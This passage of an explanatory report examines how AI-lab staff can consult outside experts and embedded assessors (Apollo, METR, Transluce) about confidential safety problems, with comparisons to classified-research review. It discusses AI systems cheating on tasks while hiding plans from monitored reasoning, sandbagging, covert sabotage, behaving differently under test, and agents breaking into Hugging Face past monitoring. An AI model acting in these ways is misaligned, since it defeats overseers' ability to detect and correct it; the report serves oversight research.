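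The user submits a question through Tor, a network that hides who is connecting. AIWI's staff help refine the question, agree with the user on suitable experts, and pass messages between them. By default, the user and the experts do not learn each other's identities. AIWI's *Third Opinion* page gives the example of Tom, who has noticed that his lab doesn't publish its test results and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him turn this into questions about when a lab should publish and what other labs have done. Tom gets his answers after about three weeks and can apply them to facts he has told nobody.

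Users may not include confidential information in their questions. AIWI asks them to consider whether a well-informed member of their own team could tell who had sent the question. This is a strict test, because colleagues know far more about the situation than an outside expert does. *Launching Third Opinion* gives another reason for the rule: a court could force the founders to hand over conversations they have not yet deleted. They delete each conversation after 21 days without activity.

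Experts must agree not to share the question or reveal that it came through the service, but they may use it in their own research. AIWI argues that a stricter promise would be unworkable, because anyone qualified to answer is probably already studying something similar. These terms are easier for experts to accept than an NDA with a lab, but they also give researchers a good reason to keep secrets out of their questions.

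AIWI asks whether a question stems from a concern that the user's organisation may be acting against the public interest. A researcher who only wants to know why a model's reasoning has changed might not qualify for the service, but one who fears that the lab will release a model it cannot monitor would. If the release is three weeks away, however, the answer may come too late.

In July 2026, AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* page still presented Third Opinion as the first step for a worried employee. AIWI's account of the service does not include how many people have used it or how often the advice changed what they did. Anonymity and the deletion of old conversations would make these figures hard to track, but AIWI could publish a yearly count without exposing anyone.

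The evidence that people need the service is stronger than the evidence that they use it. In the 2025 interview, AIWI's founder Karl Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that about half of the AI workers AIWI surveyed had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, so many potential users had probably never heard of Third Opinion. AIWI found its respondents largely through its network and did not collect their names, so they may not be typical of lab employees.

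### Three versions of one question

The researcher with the cheating model could write the question in three ways. The details below are invented.

| Version | What the expert reads | Advice it can yield | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract** | What could make a model's plans disappear from its written reasoning while its behaviour stays the same? How would you tell the causes apart? | Known causes, and a test for each | Nothing about the lab, unless the expert knows who is asking |
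| **Redacted** | Two versions of a model cheated on about the same share of coding tasks. A reader could see the plan in most of the first version's cheating but in little of the second's. Several things changed in training. | Which cause is likeliest and which test to run first | Some lab has a recent model that is harder to monitor |
| **Full** | The model's name, exact rates, samples of its reasoning, every change in training (including a new penalty on long reasoning) and a release date in three weeks | A diagnosis based on the samples, an experiment to confirm it, and a view on delaying the release | An unreleased model, a training method and a commercial plan |

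The abstract version can still be useful. An expert might suggest running the same test on versions of the model saved during training to find out when the plans disappeared and what had changed just before. The researcher could do this inside the lab without revealing anything more.

With the redacted version, the expert can start to rule out explanations. The expert might ask whether the second model's reasoning is much shorter than the first's. If it is, the second model may be leaving out steps, and if the lengths are similar, it may be writing something other than its real plan. The expert would need the full version to read the reasoning and notice, for example, that the plan is still there in a private shorthand that the lab's readers had mistaken for nonsense.

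Starting with the abstract version also helps with the problem Moss and Bridge describe. The researcher learns from the expert's first answer which facts matter. If that answer depends mainly on whether the lab penalised long reasoning, the researcher can ask the manager for permission to reveal that one fact. The manager can judge that request much more easily than a request to "discuss the model with METR".

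The first two versions hide the lab less well from a scientist who knows the researcher. That scientist already knows where the researcher works, even if the message comes from a personal account, so the abstract question alone suggests that the lab has seen plans disappear from a model's reasoning. The question would reveal less if the lab had already published such a result, or if the researcher often discussed the subject with that scientist.

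An anonymous question protects the source better, but each detail reduces the number of people who could have sent it. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems at AI companies. If there are 3,000, and one in 20 studies models' written reasoning, that leaves 150. If a fifth of those work on a model that is close to release, 30 remain. If a fifth of the 30 have seen cheating stay level while the visible plans disappeared, only six people could have sent the redacted version. An expert who has met most of them might recognise the sender from a favourite phrase. AIWI suggests running a language model on one's own computer to remove such habits of style, but rewording cannot hide a result that only one lab has seen.

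The expert may also work out the source later. If a lab releases a model the following month and reports that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, the expert will probably connect the report to the researcher's question. The model will be public by then, but the expert may still have learned something the lab left out of its report, such as how many things it had changed in training. Before sending a redacted question, the researcher should consider what the lab is about to publish as well as what is already public. If the expert would probably identify the lab anyway, redaction makes the advice worse without protecting much, and the researcher should ask the lab to share the full version under an NDA.

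## Outside assessors working under contract

Signing a separate NDA for every question takes time and leaves each decision to whichever manager receives the request. A lab can instead sign one contract with an outside organisation, agreeing in advance what it may examine, which of its staff may do so and what they may publish. Employees who talk to an approved assessor about an approved subject then have documented permission and don't need to rely on custom.

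### Testing before release

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4. In November 2025 it said it gives some testers early versions of a model to test with their own methods, asks others to review OpenAI's methods, and invites specialists to try a model on problems from their field. Testers of GPT-5 examined whether it could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems or deceive the people overseeing it. Several testers could read the model's raw chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) that would not show in its final answers.

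The reviews of methods come closest to consultation. OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss required computing power and skills that few organisations outside the big labs have, so OpenAI did not ask outside assessors to repeat it. Instead, over several weeks, it showed them the confidential results and details of its retraining method, and collected their recommendations. It adopted some of these in the final procedure and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

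The contracts for this testing gave OpenAI a lot of control. In the excerpts it published, confidential information includes the assessor's own findings, any output from an unreleased model and the terms of the contract. Assessors need written approval before they publish, and OpenAI checks their drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy. It offers all assessors payment that never depends on the results, and some decline it.

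The accuracy check can catch mistakes, but it also lets a company delay a finding that it merely disputes. Keeping the contract terms secret is a bigger problem, because an assessor who can't describe them may be unable to tell readers what the lab refused to show. OpenAI did approve reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so it did not use its control to keep everything private.

In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would secretly sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public report after each company had approved what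 non-public information it could reveal. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. An investigation like this needs different access from a model test. The investigators have to read records of the agents' actions, find out why the company's monitoring did not stop them, and talk to the people who set up the experiment.

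Apollo Research, an assessor that specialises in scheming (AI models covertly working against their developers), used the Hugging Face incident to argue for much deeper access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

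Apollo gives three reasons why late testing misses serious problems. A model can do harm while only the lab is using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those. Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

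Apollo was trying to become an embedded assessor, with staff working inside labs, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. Even so, the Hugging Face case supports its first two reasons well. The case involved no public release, and better monitoring might have stopped the agents whatever they were inclined to do.

### What the labs promised in September 2026

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to stronger outside assessment, and on 12 September Altman responded by pledging that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the accord pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could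 keep it by hiring one firm to run one test.

OpenAI said on 22 September that it would open its models to outsiders during training as well as before launch. It named no partner and set no access terms that day, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, it published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

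OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed a safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Assessors would also try to get past a model's safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work, and test how agents behave around access controls under realistic conditions.

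Under the principles, labs could request redactions and would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay resembles an embargo on a software flaw. Like Google's Project Zero, an assessor would need a publication date that the lab cannot change on its own.

Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might "not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if labs ignored their findings. It proposed that each assessment start from a specific safety claim by the developer, which the assessor then tries to verify or refute. That would make it harder for a lab to offer broad reassurance based on a narrow test, because readers could compare the claim with what the assessor had been able to examine.

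### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It had also taken on SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data,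 legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. However, METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a government and have legal powers, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings.

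Three weeks later METR published two results. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

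Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts would be most useful for interpreting evidence like this, but they cannot see it. The redactions may still be right, since rivals would want a description of what makes AI research faster. Anthropic could reduce the drawbacks by letting a second assessor read the same evidence under the same terms.

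The report also describes a broader right to redact than the October terms, which limited redactions to a few narrow categories. According to METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the post. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, but an employee or reader who knew only the October announcement would have expected fewer redactions.

In its second publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and other non-public data, so Anthropic could not dismiss the disagreement as uninformed. The disagreement is also some evidence that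 this access had not made METR reluctant to criticise the company.

Access does not guarantee a good assessment. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, said Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is hard to repeat because the next team may get different access to a different model.

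Google DeepMind has had outsiders test its models before release. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo and other firms.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside a model as it works. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use, the stages that Apollo had complained outsiders could not see.

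| | What it examines | Time and staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of changes in training, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
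| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what the company's own tests missed | A first phase covering that one run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | One report, with no results about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
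| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded as the work continues | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee beforehand, and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. This vetting is reasonable for people who will read unreleased models' reasoning, but a company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce's staff work on site, on OpenAI's devices. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

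Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers only the cost of computing, the devices and a temporary workspace. An unpaid assessor has less reason to please the company. It may still want to be invited back, though, and Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because a lab may never release its most capable model. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing specific about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management can at least act on a bad result.

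If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to OpenAI's contact person and then to its executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This gives Transluce a better appeal than an employee has when a manager refuses a consultation, because the committee doesn't have to consider shareholders' interests. However, every step is within the OpenAI group, and the only thing an assessor can do after losing the appeal is disclose the outcome publicly.

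Goodfire's role differs from the others'. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks much like contract work, because its findings are meant above all to help OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might one day sell itself to the lab is in an awkward position to criticise it in public, though that matters less if its job is to give advice. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which in other fields usually stop people moving straight from an auditor to the company they audited.

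### What assessors may publish from conversations with staff

Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees, but it may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team added a penalty on long reasoning, and that a model's plans disappeared from its written reasoning soon afterwards. Apollo could look for the penalty in the training records and compare versions of the model from before and after the change. If both support the engineer's account, Apollo doesn't need OpenAI to attest to it, though OpenAI can still ask Apollo to redact the details of the penalty. If Apollo has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI refuses,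 the public report could say that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to whether misbehaviour could be detected, but could not reveal what the engineer said.

Such a rule makes sense because employees make mistakes, repeat rumours and describe plans that their team has since dropped. An assessor who published a casual remark as fact could mislead readers and harm the lab unfairly. Staff may also speak more openly if they know their words won't appear in a report the following month, and a contact person in Korbak's position would no longer have to treat every sentence as if it might be published.

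The rule works badly for facts that nobody has written down. An engineer might tell Apollo that a manager discouraged further testing because the release date was close, or that nobody on the team believes a certain test still works. Nobody could confirm either statement by examining a checkpoint. OpenAI would have the strongest motive to refuse an attestation in these cases. Readers would learn little from the refusal, because a company may also refuse when a statement is false or contains a real trade secret.

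A request for attestation can also expose the employee. OpenAI learns from it what someone said, and the company already knows which employees have approval to talk to Apollo. If 12 people have approval and only two of them worked on the penalty, their manager could quickly guess who spoke. Korbak's dismissal gives staff a reason to worry about this even if OpenAI never uses an attestation request against anyone.

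Assessors can protect their sources to some extent. Apollo could ask for all records of changes to a training run, so that its request does not repeat one engineer's remark, or ask several people the same question before it seeks confirmation. When OpenAI declines an attestation, it could help by saying whether the statement is wrong, confidential or something it cannot check. The Safety and Security Committee could then look at the refusals based on confidentiality.

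### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers think the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's employees discuss their work.

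OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Restricting outsiders' access to Slack is reasonable, since it contains customer matters, personal conversations and much else unrelated to safety. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and employees don't usually need permission to talk to each other. Transluce describes its own access as neither "employee-level" nor "employee-like". Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but notes that it presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI has probably met the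 terms of the accord, which set a lower standard than the pledge.

Assessors answer their critics by saying they can at least be open about the limits they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" to mean Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions of its work, and treats this right as an essential part of the deal. This clearly improves on the 2025 contract excerpts, in which the terms themselves were secret. An assessor who accepts narrow access, unlike one who refuses, may also learn enough to ask for more next time. But the lab can advertise the assessor's presence from the first day, and people who never open the report will not see the caveats.

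Apollo used this right within three weeks. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and that he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

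OpenAI's announcement gives Meinke's complaint some support. For the first stage of the work, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, and their training checkpoints. The word "selected" leaves room for a slow start, and Chen's reference to initial access suggests that more may follow. But Apollo has only four months, so access in the third month will be much less useful than the same access in the first.

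Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo's access was too limited to assess the claims it was supposed to examine. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has taught a model to work against its developers, that this would have happened in one of ten equally likely parts of training, and that Apollo would spot it 80% of the time if it examined the right part. If Apollo sees all ten parts and finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls from 10% to about 2%. If it sees only one part and finds nothing, the chance falls to just over 9%, so a clean result from the narrower assessment would be accurate but offer almost no reassurance.

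Finding a problem would be informative even if Apollo could see only part of training. OpenAI could therefore let Apollo choose which part to examine, as METR can choose its priorities within the run it is assessing. This would reveal no more confidential information than if OpenAI chose the part, and readers would not have to wonder whether Apollo had been shown the part with the fewest problems.

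### Standards for assessors and assessments

Two general frameworks exist for judging outside assessments, although OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet. One of them, AEF-1, sets minimum standards for assessors' independence, their access and what they disclose. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

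Transluce is fairly independent. It takes no payment and has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI approves its staff and can request redactions. Its access is the weakest point, because OpenAI chooses the models and tests and can decline any request for more. Transluce can publish the conditions and OpenAI's refusals, but no results about internal-only models. Describing the assessment only as "independent" would leave out all of these details.

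*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Each higher level generally requires more access and less reliance on the company's word.

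The Transluce pilot is near the bottom of this scale because it lasts six weeks and covers tests that OpenAI selected. Apollo has four months and could support a stronger conclusion if it gets the records it expected. METR's work at Anthropic goes further, with broad access to tools and staff. None of these arrangements reaches AAL-4, because the assessors mostly rely on systems that the lab controls and have no independent way to tell whether a record is missing. An assessor at this stage can therefore rule out honest mistakes much more confidently than deliberate deception, though that doesn't necessarily mean anyone is hiding something.

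### Can an employee ask an assessor for advice?

The question from the researcher with the cheating model closely fits Apollo's work at OpenAI. One of the four claims Apollo is examining is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, and a model that still cheats but no longer writes down its plans is evidence against that claim. If OpenAI has approved the researcher and the model is within the agreed scope, the researcher can show Apollo the test results without a new NDA. If OpenAI has not approved the researcher, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI first, which takes time but gives the researcher a decision to point to later.

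At Anthropic, the same researcher could go to METR's team much as they would to a colleague. The open invitation to share information removes most of the uncertainty the three dismissed researchers complained about, at least for conversations with METR.

However, an assessor is not always the right adviser. If Apollo suggests how to make the model's plans visible again, it may later have to judge whether its own suggestion worked. For the same reason, financial auditors face strict limits on consulting for the companies they audit. Apollo could avoid the conflict by having one person advise and another assess the result, though this is hard in a team of six. Goodfire could advise more freely because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

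The best expert may also be outside these organisations, perhaps a university scientist who has spent a year on the same problem. A contract with Apollo does not allow Apollo's staff to pass the memo on to that scientist. If someone at the lab decided the question was worth the effort, the lab could invite the scientist in for an afternoon on terms adapted from the pilots, with a named purpose, a lab computer in a meeting room and an agreed rule on what the scientist may say afterwards.

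## How classified research is reviewed

Governments have shown secret research to chosen outsiders since the Second World War, and have standing rules for who may see it and who receives the criticism. Nuclear weapons designers, like AI researchers with an unreleased model, cannot publish their work for others to check, even though a mistake could be catastrophic. They rely instead on criticism from people the government has already approved.

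### Clearance and need to know

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. To read it, a person must have a clearance, which the government grants after looking into their background, finances and foreign ties. They must also have a need to know, meaning that whoever controls the information has decided they need it for an official task. For example, a submarine engineer with a Top Secret clearance cannot read Top Secret information about spy satellites unless an official task requires it.

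The need-to-know rule exists to limit how much any one cleared person can give away, because investigators make mistakes and people change. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had a clearance throughout the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. The rule's drawback is that the person who controls a secret may not realise who could use it. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 thought this had kept agencies from putting together what they knew, and wanted them to share more by default.

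The scientist who could explain the cheating model has an obvious need to know but no equivalent of a clearance. Many of the lab's own staff have its trust but cannot help. OpenAI's vetting of Transluce's staff is roughly a private clearance, though it covers only one project at one company. Government agencies often accept each other's clearances, so two cleared scientists at different institutions can start talking as soon as both have a reason to.

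### How the weapons laboratories check each other

The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories design the nuclear explosive parts of US warheads, and Sandia National Laboratories designs most of the other components. Nuclear test explosions had been the most direct way to find out whether a design worked, but the United States stopped them in 1992. The laboratories came to rely much more on computer simulation and on criticism from one another.

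The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) estimated that each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, from casual consultations with colleagues to formal inquiries. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half involve only the laboratory's own staff. Roughly a quarter bring in people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and another quarter include experts from outside it, such as academics or British weapons scientists.

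The two laboratories' directors and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the government agency that oversees the laboratories, set up a more formal process in 2008. Each director chooses questions about the safety, reliability and effectiveness of the weapons his laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory answers them with its own computer models and reports directly to the director who asked. The two laboratories' models differ in basic ways, including their equations for plutonium. If the laboratories still get the same answer, they have good reason to trust it. Otherwise, they look for the cause of the difference.

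The Los Alamos director also hears from other reviewers before writing a yearly letter on the state of the weapons. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the schedule.

| Reviewers | Who they are | What they examine | Who receives their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Livermore teams** | One team for each of four Los Alamos weapons | Mainly nuclear performance, using Livermore's own methods | Los Alamos technical staff in April, the director in August |
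| **Director's red team** | Experts from all three laboratories, in a team that the director sets up to challenge the assessments | Draft reports, and interviews with managers and staff | Weapons managers and the director, by August |
| **Military advisers** | Retired civilian and military weapons experts | Briefings from the laboratories and the armed forces in June | The head of US Strategic Command, who writes a separate letter |

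The director sets up the red team and chooses questions for the Livermore teams, but cannot keep their findings private, because the law requires the letter to summarise them. The letter goes to the secretaries of energy and defence by 30 September, then to the president, who forwards it to Congress by 15 March. The detailed criticism can stay among specialists, while people with power over the director still learn its main points.

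Some of the most useful reviewers knew little about weapons. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems found that a safety signal contained a mathematical error, which Sandia's internal reviews had missed, and the US Air Force made changes as a result. Someone with a background in nuclear fuel suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The National Academies concluded that a panel made up only of insiders may be too close to a technology to notice its subtle weaknesses.

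The committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear example, but without nuclear tests some missed problems would never be discovered. The committee also thought peer review might help most before the reviewers arrive, when designers recalculate everything and notice their own mistakes. An AI researcher who writes a careful question for an outside expert may notice their own mistakes in the same way, even if the lab refuses to send it.

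The process has weaknesses that an AI lab would recognise. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance, except for major reviews, on when to hold a review, whom to include or what to do with the findings. Staff increasingly move between the two and share computer code, which could make both laboratories prone to the same errors.

In a design study for a new warhead, two teams had to criticise each other's work in a large meeting that included officials from the Pentagon and the NNSA. The designs improved, but the meeting left lasting resentment. The committee recommended letting designers answer technical criticism before anyone presents the results to outsiders. By contrast, directors said the yearly exchange worked because it had no winner or loser and no funding depended on it.

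Rival AI labs would find it much harder to review each other's secret work. Los Alamos and Livermore compete for prestige and projects, but the same government owns their secrets, so neither loses business when the other learns something. If OpenAI's researchers examined an unreleased Anthropic model, they would still know what they had seen when they went back to building their own. Two outside assessors could instead read the same records, use different methods and report separately to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

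### JASON, the advisers who choose themselves

JASON is a group of 30 to 40 scientists, mostly academics, who advise the US government on technical questions. About 20 physicists founded it in 1960. All members have top-secret clearances, and they meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, according to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011). Government agencies bring them questions, which must be specific and answerable. The members reply with calculations and technical arguments, stay out of policy, and report to the agency that asked. Between half and three quarters of their studies are classified.

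JASON chooses its own members, whereas the Pentagon picks most of its other scientific advisers, many of whom come from the defence industry. Around 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to admit three people. JASON refused, saying they did not meet its standards, although DARPA supplied nearly half of its budget and its other contracts went through the agency. A more senior Pentagon office then took over DARPA's role. Finkbeiner concludes that a government wanting disinterested advice needs an adviser independent enough to end the relationship.

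That independence is valuable when others are too polite to criticize a project. Finkbeiner describes a hypothetical agency director whose technology does not work and whose own advisory board recommends more research rather than say so. The director can ask JASON instead. In a real case, the Pentagon cancelled an army electric gun project after JASON found that nobody could realistically make the gun small enough to fit on a tank.

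JASON's members believe secret science especially needs their advice, because small, isolated groups do the work without ordinary peer review and can lose touch with reality. They think they have saved the government billions of dollars, but this is hard to check because JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice and most of its reports go into classified programmes. Agencies that use the group call it objective but also often arrogant and naive.

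Refusing to please sponsors is also risky. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract through which other agencies commissioned JASON's studies, and the office responsible would not explain why, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Department of Energy, Congress and other parts of the government helped save JASON. When JASON survived another contract competition the following year, FAS (2020) observed that demand for such independent evaluations is limited.

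An AI version of JASON could be a standing group of scientists whom several labs had vetted in advance. It would choose its own members and take narrow technical questions at short notice. It would need several sponsors, because a group that depended on OpenAI alone could not survive a quarrel like JASON's with DARPA. But many suitable scientists already have ties to a lab, and few academics can give up every summer. JASON paid $850 a day in 2004, about a tenth of what its members could earn from industry.

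### Prepublication review

When reviewers have clearances, their criticism stays among people allowed to see classified work. Writing intended for a wider audience may have to go through prepublication review. To get access to secrets, CIA officers and many other intelligence staff sign an agreement to submit their writing to the government before publishing it. The duty lasts for life and covers memoirs, novels, articles and speeches if they touch on intelligence work. CIA authors have to submit a draft before they show it to an editor or co-author, so the rule also restricts getting private advice on it.

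The CIA aims to reply to authors within 30 days, the limit a federal appeals court set in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Long manuscripts often take longer, especially if several agencies have to check them. The reviewers may require the author to remove classified information, but not criticism of the agency. An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Judges examine the agency's reasons, but usually defer to its view of what would be dangerous to publish.

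In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over all his earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had broken his promise to let the agency review it before publication. The court did so even though the government did not claim, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained any classified information.

The majority argued that a former officer cannot reliably judge what is harmful, since the CIA knows about other sources and operations that a seemingly harmless detail might expose. Foreign agencies might also stop sharing secrets with an agency whose staff decided for themselves what was safe to reveal. Three justices dissented, arguing that Snepp had not profited from any secret and that the agency would have had to let him publish the book if he had submitted it.

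Aschenbrenner's defence was that he had removed the sensitive details before sharing his document. That defence would not have helped Snepp, but Snepp knew where to send his manuscript and when he could expect an answer. OpenAI's published rules don't name an office that must answer requests to consult outsiders, or set a deadline for answering them. A company that offers no review has a weaker case for punishing someone who shares information without it.

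Five former government employees challenged the system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). They argued that the rules were unclear about what authors had to submit, gave officials "sweeping discretion to suppress speech" and lacked safeguards against censorship, according to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*. They also complained of long delays. One of them, Mark Fallon, a former counterterrorism investigator, said the Pentagon had held up his book on prisoner abuse for more than seven months. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It found that the reviews were a reasonable way to protect secrets and that the rules were clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove. Because the case never went to trial, the ruling does not establish how fairly or quickly the agencies apply those rules.

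### Overclassification, delay and rank

Some officials who worked with classified information have said that too much of it is classified. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classification was excessive. Erwin Griswold had argued in the Supreme Court against publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but wrote in 1989 that there was "massive overclassification". He thought officials were mostly trying to avoid embarrassment. These are estimates and opinions, since nobody can publicly audit a representative sample of secrets.

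Even honest officials are likely to classify too much because, like a lab's managers, they hear about harmful releases but rarely about needless secrecy. Defenders of classification reply that a reviewer cannot always tell how one fact will combine with others, and that a release cannot be undone. These points justify caution in doubtful cases, but not secrecy with no set date for review.

Some delay is defensible, because a book that mentions three agencies may need three sets of reviewers. But a delay can have the same effect as a refusal, since an article about a current policy is of little use after the decision has been made. A lab could reduce this problem by reviewing short questions faster than long reports.

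The plaintiffs in *Edgar* also alleged that the agencies review work by favoured former officials more quickly and leniently. In 2014 The Washington Post reported that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, had let his publisher begin editing and copying his memoir before the agency approved it. The government did not sue him. Matt Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL, did not submit his manuscript about the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and in 2016 he agreed to give up at least $6.6 million. Panetta did submit his, so rank may not explain the whole difference.

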